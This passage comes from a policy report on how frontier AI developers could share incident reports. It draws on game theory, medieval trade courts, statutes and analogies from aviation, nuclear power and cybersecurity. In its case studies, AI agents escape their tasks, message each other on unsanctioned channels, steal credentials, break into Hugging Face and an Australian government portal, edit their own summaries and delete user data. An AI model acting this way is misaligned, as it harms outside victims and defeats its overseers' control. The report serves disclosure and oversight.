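Mistaken suspicions are a bigger difficulty. Suppose that in one month out of twenty the developers wrongly conclude that one of them has cheated. An agreement that ends for good at the first suspicion will last twenty months on average, even if nobody has withheld anything.

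A temporary suspension is more forgiving, but it has to be long enough to deter withholding. With *T* at 5, a one-month suspension never does, because the developer gains 2 now and loses at most 2 later, which is worth less than 2 now. If the rival notices the withholding one time in four, the suspension has to last more than four months. Developers should therefore be slow to suspend each other, and should not lift a suspension after a few weeks.

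### What a finish line does

A developer gives next month less weight if it thinks the race may be over by then, with one company so far ahead that it no longer needs its rivals' reports. If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of this, the weight cannot be higher than 0.9. With *T* at 5 and a one-in-ten chance of being noticed, even a weight of 0.9 is too low for sharing to last.

The limit is less strict than it looks, at least for companies that exchange files every month. A 9 percent monthly chance that the race ends amounts to about 68 percent over a year, and few executives are likely to be that sure the race will end within a year. For companies that exchange files once a year, a 9 percent chance over the whole year is enough to put sharing in doubt. Frequent exchanges help, provided that each one gives the rival a new chance to notice what is missing.

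A race with a decisive finish also changes the payoffs. Near the end, a small advantage may decide who wins, which raises both *T* and the minimum weight. The eventual winner will not need its rivals' reports, so the threat to stop sending them becomes a much weaker deterrent.

Sharing can continue if developers are uncertain which month will be the last. If they all know, none of them has a reason to share in that month, because there is no later sharing to protect. Sharing in the month before can't secure sharing in the last month, so they have no reason to share then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first.

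Nobody knows whether AI development has a finish line of this kind, but the agreement depends more on what executives believe. OpenAI's charter, as Felstead quotes it, expresses concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". According to Holland & Knight, Amodei argued in September 2026 that using AI to build better AI had begun to shorten the time between model generations. An executive who takes this to mean that one company will soon win will put less weight on next year's reports. If the lead keeps changing hands, the company ahead today can expect to need its rivals again.

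### A judge who cannot punish anyone

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from all over Europe met at fairs in Champagne, now part of France. They often dealt with strangers, and a merchant who cheated could be home before anyone caught him. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how such merchants could trust each other without a state to enforce their contracts.

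If every merchant knows how the others have behaved, they need no judge. The next merchant a cheat meets will refuse to deal honestly with him, even though that merchant has lost nothing himself. If merchants know nothing about each other's past and never meet the same partner twice, they all cheat. Milgrom and colleagues put a private judge between these extremes. He keeps records but has no police, and a trade under his eye goes like this:

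1. Before dealing, each merchant pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has unpaid judgments against him.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. If one cheats, the other can complain, but only if he paid the fee. Making the complaint also costs him something.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge records a refusal, and other merchants stop trading honestly with the offender.

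The damages have to be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and complaining worthwhile. They also have to be low enough that the cheat would rather pay than lose his future trade. Damages can meet these requirements even under quite bad conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a cheat makes seven times the profit of an honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost. Merchants still trade honestly if they put a weight of at least 0.9 on the next trade.

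The judge might demand bribes by threatening to give an honest merchant a bad record. Milgrom and colleagues show that merchants can resist this if they expect a judge who gets one bribe to keep asking for more. The merchants then stay away, and the judge loses his fees. Milgrom and colleagues consider it harder to stop a judge from taking money from a cheat to hide a bad record. An industry body that is funded by its members' fees faces a similar temptation.

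The story is doubtful as history. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reviewed the historical evidence and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The counts of Champagne ran the main courts, and towns and churches ran others. The wardens who supervised the fairs were the counts' officials, and by the 1260s they could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and jail them. If a debtor went home, the wardens could write to the authorities there. After at least three letters, they could threaten to bar all his town's merchants from the fairs.

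Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation probably mattered too. But evidence from the fairs cannot show that a record of cheats is enough by itself, because merchants who relied on each other's reputations could also go to court. The model shows only that a record could be enough if the model's assumptions hold.

The fairs' decline also matters to anyone who wants a government to run an exchange. After Champagne passed to the French crown, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at a fair in January 1297 and sold their goods. Yearly tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. The power to punish cheats had helped make the fairs safe, but the crown used it against merchants who had done nothing wrong.

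### Five developers are not a fair

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If the body kept a record of who had broken promises to share, it would look a lot like the private judge. But developers have little need for a judge to pass on this information, since five companies can call each other. A group can manage without a judge, by Milgrom and colleagues' reasoning, if all its members know how the others have behaved.

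Developers do not know when another developer has cheated. A merchant who opens a bale and finds bad cloth can complain, but a developer that never receives a warning does not know that it should have had one. A judge who waited for complaints would therefore hear few cases, and the record would stay clean whether or not the companies were honest. To be useful, the judge would have to be able to inspect members' files.

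A boycott also hurts the companies that impose it much more when the group is small. A medieval merchant who refused to trade with a cheat could find another partner. If five developers contribute equally and expel one, each of the others loses a quarter of the reports it used to receive. In a group of three, each loses half, and in a group of two, the company that ends the exchange loses as much as the cheat. The others will be tempted to forgive, and the cheat may count on it. They will find it especially hard to expel the developer with the most dangerous models, because its incidents are the ones they most need to hear about.

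A penalty short of expulsion suits a small group better. Suppose *T* is still 5, the weight on next month is 0.9, and the chance of being noticed is one in four. A penalty worth less than 8 would not deter withholding, because the developer gains 2 each time and is penalized only one time in four. If the penalty were worth more than 18, the offender would leave rather than accept it. In theory, any penalty between 8 and 18 works. It could be a payment to a safety research fund, or a period in which the offender sends reports but receives none.

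Milgrom and colleagues also point out that reputation works better when it covers more traders and more trades. A merchant could cheat once at a small fair and then go back to Champagne, where his record was still clean. If the Frontier Model Forum and the new standards body kept separate records, a developer could likewise cheat at one and keep a clean record at the other. The two should at least tell each other which members are in good standing, and they should make it hard for a company expelled from one to start afresh at the other.

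The model's most useful rule for developers is that only merchants who pay the judge's fee can complain to him. This gives each merchant a selfish reason to do what the group needs. An agreement to share incident reports could do the same by limiting each month's reports to members who have filed their own. A member with no incidents would file a signed statement that it had none. It could lie, but if a leaked log or a lawsuit later revealed an incident, the other members could compare the evidence with the statement. A court would find that comparison much easier than deciding what a silent company ought to have shared.

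## Sharing incident data: what to report, to whom and how fast

Developers who promise each other a monthly incident report, or a signed statement that they had no incidents, first have to agree on what an incident is, what goes into a report, when it is due and who receives it.

The Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is usually voluntary, runs all the time and goes in several directions. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority of an event that meets a set definition, generally because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an event, often while it is still going on, and repairing the damage. The Forum runs an information-sharing exchange, and it said in slides for a government workshop in May 2026 that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

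A developer may have to report one incident to several parties. If its agent breaks into another company's network, the developer has to stop the agent and phone the victim. It may also have to notify an authority, and rival developers will want to know what to look for in their own logs. Using a single form for all of them would delay the warning to the victim and give rivals too much information.

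### What counts as an incident

Harm is the easiest thing to build a definition on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents and hazards. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) counts as an incident because users really lost their data. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) counts as a hazard, since the harm was plausible but had not happened. (An AI system writes the explanations for these labels.)

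A hazard in this sense can be a company's prediction about its next model or an agent's escape that did no damage. The escape is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Developers can learn far more from it than from a prediction, because engineers can study what caused it before anyone gets hurt.

A definition of "incident" based on harm would leave out cases like the "wiki incident". In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Any developer whose agents can reach the internet would want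 to know about this, even though nobody was hurt and posting on a wiki would hardly count as a break-in.

An exchange between developers could instead define an incident by what the model did. A member would report any event in which a model, without permission,

- reached a system outside its task,
- obtained or used somebody else's credentials,
- changed or deleted data,
- hid its actions from the people supervising it, or
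- communicated with other agents through a channel that nobody had set up for them.

Failed attempts would count too. This definition covers the wiki, the deleted files and the attack on Hugging Face, but not wrong answers or ordinary bugs.

This definition is broad, and the Forum warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that readers miss the serious ones. It would therefore keep near misses out of mandatory reporting and leave them to voluntary channels. That reasoning is sensible for a public authority with a small staff but less persuasive for an exchange among five developers. If each developer had about 80 incidents, the number OpenAI disclosed to California, they would send about 400 reports in total, which a few engineers could read.

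The members would also need a rule for counting incidents. One of the six reports that OpenAI published in September covers 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. One company might count that as one incident and another as 27. The simplest rule would be to file one report for each cause and state how often the behaviour occurred and how many runs the company searched. OpenAI points out that its own reports do not show how common such behaviour is.

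### What goes into a report

California and New York ask developers for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether they were using the model internally. That is enough to alert an official, but an engineer at another company could not do much with it. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also report the chain of events, the root cause and any related near misses.

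A rival has other needs again. It wants to find out whether its own models do the same thing, so a useful report would include

- what the model was supposed to do, and what it did instead;
- which safeguards failed, and which one finally worked;
- how the developer noticed, and how long that took;
- what to search for in one's own logs; and
- what the developer does not know yet.

The last item is easy to leave out, but it matters because early accounts are often wrong. Hugging Face first reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected the reported length of the attack and the description of the datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that on 30 July Hugging Face also corrected what it had said about the role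 of outside parties. Reports should therefore carry version numbers, and a member should be able to correct one without the others treating the correction as an admission of bad faith.

### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and California's SB 53 define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The definition rests partly on "catastrophic risk", the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the reporting section of SB 53.

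| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, to companies that sign |
| What a developer must report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | The same | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
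| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware that its model was involved |
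| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

In California and New York, a developer that loses control of a model does not have to report it if nobody is hurt, unless the deception clause applies. That clause excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, and it applies only if the model's behaviour shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. A lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The attack fits the EU's category of cybersecurity breaches better, but the EU's rules mainly concern models on the market, and most of the agents ran a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki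 incident does not fit the code neatly either.

New York gives developers three days to report an incident and California gives them 15, but when the countdown starts may matter more than how long it lasts. If it starts only once an incident is confirmed, a company can spend weeks confirming what happened and still report on time. New York partly prevents this by also starting the countdown when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Developers could copy that wording into their own agreement, though it would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

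The Forum reasonably objects to short deadlines because companies will send guesses if a report is due before anyone can have worked out the cause. Both state laws address this by letting developers amend a report later, and the EU's code calls for a first report followed by fuller ones.

OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September 2026. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases that need a larger investigation have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have fallen into this category, according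 to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about could therefore take the longest to be made public. OpenAI has a reason to wait, because a hasty public report on an attack can expose a victim who has not finished repairs. But that risk does not justify delaying a private warning.

### Who should get what

The times in this table are one workable arrangement, based on what each recipient can do with the information. No existing rule sets all of them.

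| Recipient | What it needs | When | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation the model attacked | Everything about its own systems, and a person to call | Within a day of a reasonable suspicion | Secrets that have nothing to do with the attack |
| Other developers | The behaviour, the failed safeguard and the signs to look for | Within 72 hours, with corrections later | The model's name, release plans and flaws the victim has not fixed |
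| An authority | The harm, the victim and the developer's response | By the legal deadline | Nothing the law requires |
| The public | What happened and what changed | On a date the victim knows in advance | Details that would help an attacker |

Developers can't rely on the authorities to warn their rivals. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies. Under the New York State Senate's text, the new office may send them to other governmental bodies. Neither law provides for sending them to another developer. Rivals will get only an anonymised summary once a year. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's list of required reports, and New York's is due a year later. A flaw that a developer finds in January 2027 might not appear in California's summary until January 2028.

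### What the Forum's members have shared

The Forum's agreement of March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The last category includes "model autonomy", so a member could use the agreement to tell the others about an agent that had escaped. At first only the six member companies could take part, which left out SpaceX, the maker of Grok. The Forum hopes to bring in other frontier developers.

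Among other safety uses, the agreement permits generating training data to close a known safety gap, so it seems to allow the training that developers need to fix a jailbreak.

In February 2026 the Forum described the agreement's first results in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, from collections of jailbreaks to better safety protocols, and had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts. These prompts ask for knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, as many biology questions do.

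These results are plausible, but outsiders cannot check them. In its public accounts, the Forum does not say how many reports members sent, which members sent them, or whether any described an escaped agent, and it gives no example of a report that led a company to change something. Without exposing any member's secrets, the Forum could publish yearly totals, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and the percentage of reports that led to a fix.

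### Copied models and escaped agents

The best-documented exchange through the Forum concerns a commercial threat, Chinese competitors' distillation of American models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) relies on people familiar with the matter. US officials have estimated that this copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

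A developer would rather report copying of its model than an escape by its own agent. Because the developer is the victim of the copying, the report does not embarrass it or help anyone sue it, and if a rival blocks the same group of accounts, the copier has fewer models to learn from. But the developer is at fault when its own agent breaks into a school's systems. In terms of the payoff table, a company gains little by keeping quiet about copying and may gain a lot by keeping quiet about its own failures.

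Developers' disclosures fit this, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents with their own models months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But the companies may have warned each other privately long before these public disclosures.

Developers with a common enemy still have legal worries, but *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) presents distillation as a security problem too, because a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. That framing makes distillation easier to discuss under a safety agreement.

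Members of a new exchange could begin by reporting only attacks by outsiders, so that they get used to the forms and to each other before anyone has to report a failure of its own. They may never move on to reporting their own failures, but an agreement can reduce that risk by setting a date from which members must also report incidents with their own models.

### Hugging Face: the victim knew first

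Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. ExploitGym is the cybersecurity test OpenAI was running, and JFrog makes the software server that the agents misused.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents leave each other messages on an internal server and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, around this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to similar activity during an ExploitGym run, and they advise that it need not stop | On-call staff |
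| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have taken over the server, and OpenAI takes it offline | Incident responders, whose leaders do not grasp the importance of the messages |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog, then resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent | The public, but not who was behind it |
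| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company knows of the link |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen Hugging Face credentials, and the two companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | Everybody |

The delays came before OpenAI made the connection. Once it had, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, which was faster than any of the legal deadlines required.

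OpenAI already had the information that might have prevented the attack. One team had seen agents exchange messages in May, but the people who led the response in July did not know what those messages meant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A duty to report near misses to other developers might have helped indirectly, because somebody would have had to collect the May, June and July events and describe them to people outside the company. A warning from a rival with the same problem might also have led the on-call staff to stop the run on 27 June. Both effects are guesses, and a busy company could have filed three separate reports without noticing the pattern.

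A channel for joint response could have saved a few days after the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven from start to finish by an autonomous agent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Few organisations could have built such an agent, so the frontier developers were an obvious group to ask. Hugging Face's investigators also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report does not give the date of that discovery, but if the investigators had the name by 17 July, a call between the two security teams could have identified who was responsible three days sooner.

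Three days would have mattered to OpenAI, because on 19 July its agents were still taking over more of the company's own systems, sometimes using keys that earlier agents had left behind. That time would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended on 13 July.

To make such a call possible, each developer would need a security contact who answers at any hour and has the authority to stop a run. The contact list would have to be open to companies outside the Forum, such as Hugging Face. This would take very little work compared with most of what developers would have to set up.

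Other developers waited longest. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives were publicly calling for an explanation. OpenAI gave a presentation on 5 August and published its 37-page report on 26 August, more than five weeks after it had identified its agents. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review did not cover the near misses of May and June.

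OpenAI could have sent rivals a short private notice in the week of 20 July, telling them to search their own package servers for messages between agents. It may have done so through the Forum, but outsiders have no way to know.

### Medicare: only the developer knew

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service was an Australian government website that researchers used for figures on health spending and drug subsidies. It held no personal records. An OpenAI agent got into it while looking up medical spending for an internal test. The later dates below come from emails and text messages that the government released in November 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges these messages in chronological order.

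| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | An agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | OpenAI, because nobody opens the email that day |
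| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, rates the impact "low" and takes the portal offline | The agency's executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The minister's staff inform other offices | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
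| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials on the technical details | The government, now fairly sure what the agent did |

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public after speaking to Sam Altman in New York. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

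Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email, and for almost eight of them OpenAI had not noticed the breach. An exchange with other developers could have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed only if a rival had found something similar and OpenAI had searched its old runs sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the remaining four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts".

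A deadline would have helped shorten those four weeks. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. But neither law clearly covers a breach in which nobody was hurt. Even if both had applied, OpenAI would have met them by writing to offices in New York and Sacramento, and the Australians might have heard nothing. A rule requiring developers to tell victims directly, as soon as they reasonably suspect a breach, would have helped the Australians more than either law.

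The email was reasonably good. OpenAI explained what the model had done and which files it could read, reported no sign that the model had seen patient records, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But the company sent the email to an address for tips from the public, with a subject line that did not suggest an AI system had broken into a government website. The cybersecurity team treated it as a possible software flaw, which takes days to confirm. The AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only after somebody in the minister's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute.

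The Forum warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it because nobody is responsible for receiving it. A government can fix this fairly cheaply by naming one office that takes calls from AI developers at any hour and knows whom to alert. In Australia, the email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. That delay was within the government, and no rule for developers would have removed it.

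The released messages also show that officials worried about publicity. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff read that OpenAI had begun to publish incidents within six or twelve business days and wondered whether this one was next. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim needs time to fix the vulnerability, but a veto would also let an embarrassed government hide the incident. Developers could instead put a publication date in the first notice and let the victim ask for one extension, up to a fixed limit, if it is still making repairs.

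## How aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity got rivals to share

Accidents led American airlines and nuclear utilities to share safety information. In both industries, another company had already survived nearly the same failure, but people at the company that had the accident had not heard about it. Cybersecurity had no single disaster of this kind. Companies in that field began sharing information long before a law protected them, and government audits show that few contributed to the federal exchange that followed.

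### Pilots report to NASA instead of their regulator

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

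The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, already knew that pilots would report near-collisions if it promised not to punish them. It had made that promise in 1968 and received more than 2,000 reports. In spring 1975 it opened a broader reporting programme with limited immunity, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does aviation research as well as space flight, and it has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the crash.

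It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew fills in a form and puts their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter for details.
3. They stamp the strip with the date and send it back, so that NASA no longer holds the name.
4. They remove other identifying details and add the report to a public database.
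5. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days can show the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

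NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. The total has passed two million. The counts don't measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report, and some file mainly to get the strip. Other pilots still learn about hazards from those reports.

### Airlines took three more decades to pool flight data

Flight recorders capture things that pilots may not notice and so can't report, such as a landing approach that was slightly too fast. In the 1990s US airlines began to analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Airlines and pilots' unions worried that the FAA would use the data against them. In 2001 the FAA issued a rule that it would not, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts.

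In 2007 the FAA and the airlines set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, combines the airlines' flight data with safety reports from their staff. An airline can compare its own rate of risky approaches with the group average, but it cannot see any individual rival's rate. The programme started with a few airlines and now covers about 99 percent of US airline flights.

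Individual reports took sixteen months to organise, while pooled company data took more than thirty years. The delay was partly technical, since older recorders held little data. Airlines also had more to lose than individual pilots did, because a recording could expose a fault in the whole company's training.

Pooling data does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then found more than 15,000 cases since October 2021 in which airliners and helicopters had come close near that airport. The FAA had the data but had not recognised the danger.

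### Nuclear utilities inspect each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised in time what had happened. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators new instructions, but the advice did not reach the plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same maker. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open there too. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

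In the early 1970s, nuclear utilities set up a voluntary database of equipment failures, but many plants contributed little. Utilities also had to report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that nobody was studying these reports systematically.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident, and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. INPO began sorting through event reports and warning all its members about the important ones. In 1982 it took over the failure database. The NRC had been considering making reporting to the database compulsory, but held off once INPO was in charge.

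Roughly every two years, INPO also sends a team of its own staff and experts from other utilities to each plant, where they spend about two weeks watching people work. The United States has just over fifty plant sites today, so this means about 25 visits a year. INPO later began grading the plants from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run utility has to sit among peers who know its grades.

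INPO cannot fine a member or shut down a plant, whereas FINRA, the self-regulator for US stockbrokers, has legal authority to fine its members. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains that utilities listened to INPO anyway because they believed the public would blame all of them for the next accident at any plant. Since 1975, the law has also required every US reactor owner to help pay if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Each owner's contribution was initially capped at $5 million per reactor, and the cap is now more than $150 million. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good INPO grades.

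Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the utility a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives left in early 1988. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the NRC, because a utility that ignores its peers knows a regulator with much stronger powers may step in.

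Confidentiality took the longest to settle. INPO gave the NRC copies of its event analyses on condition that the NRC did not publish them. In 1984, a campaign group requested the analyses under the Freedom of Information Act. It took until 1992, more than twelve years after INPO started, for a federal appeals court to confirm in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could keep them confidential.

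An average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities lose a lot of money when a reactor stops.

### Cybersecurity companies shared first and got protection later

In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged each important industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Members send the centre reports of attacks, and it passes on what the others need, usually without naming the victim. Banks opened the first one in 1999. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that 19 leading technology companies announced another in January 2001. Many of these companies competed directly, but the information they shared was about outsiders who attacked them.

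The federal agencies' 2014 policy statement did not fully settle companies' worries about antitrust law. Twenty months later, as Just Security notes, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The first centre had opened sixteen years earlier. The Act shields companies from antitrust and other lawsuits and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies must remove personal information before they share.

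In March 2016 the government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange through which computers automatically share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
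|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators depends heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal participant that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped sharing. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one private company joined in March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

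### Members who take more than they give

Almost all participants in the federal exchange received information without contributing any. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) reports that only 2 of 188 participants contributed in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. Of 17 participants the auditors asked, 11 said the indicators they received lacked the context they needed to decide what to do.

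Some of this is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making any. But the auditors also found mismatched file formats and participants who did not know how to send information back. The programme had no dedicated staff, and by 2018 its manager was spending only a fifth of her time on it. Many participants may also have had little to report. The audits therefore show that legal protection did not make members contribute, but not how many of those who shared nothing were withholding information.

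Economists had predicted free-riding well before the Act. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled firms that can reuse part of each other's security work. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two firms each need 12 units of protection. If neither shares, each pays for all 12. If both share and each can reuse half of the other's work, each pays for only 8, because half of the other's 8 supplies the missing 4.

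Now suppose one firm stops sharing. Its rival gets no help and has to spend 12 again. The firm that stopped can reuse half of that, so its own cost falls to 6. The table lists the firm's own cost first and its rival's second, and lower numbers are better.

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 8, 8 | 12, 6 |
| Firm withholds | 6, 12 | 12, 12 |

The firm saves 2 by withholding if its rival shares, and spends 12 either way if its rival withholds. It therefore never loses by withholding in a single round, although both firms would be better off if both shared. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms need an extra incentive to keep a sharing agreement. They also find that firms that share spend less on their own security, so overall protection can fall as well as rise.

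Gal-Or and Ghose are more hopeful. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes and competition is therefore fierce. Better security makes customers more willing to buy from either firm, which also eases price competition somewhat.

The two models differ partly in their assumptions about customers. Rivals want to help prevent the next breach if a breach at one company scares people away from the whole industry, but they have less reason to help if customers move to them instead. Neither paper can show which assumption fits AI, because both are theoretical and OpenAI's customers may react quite differently to a leaked password than to an escaped agent.

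Congress eventually decided that the government was not learning enough from voluntary sharing. A 2022 law requires companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the final rule was still pending in October 2026. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

### An Act that keeps expiring

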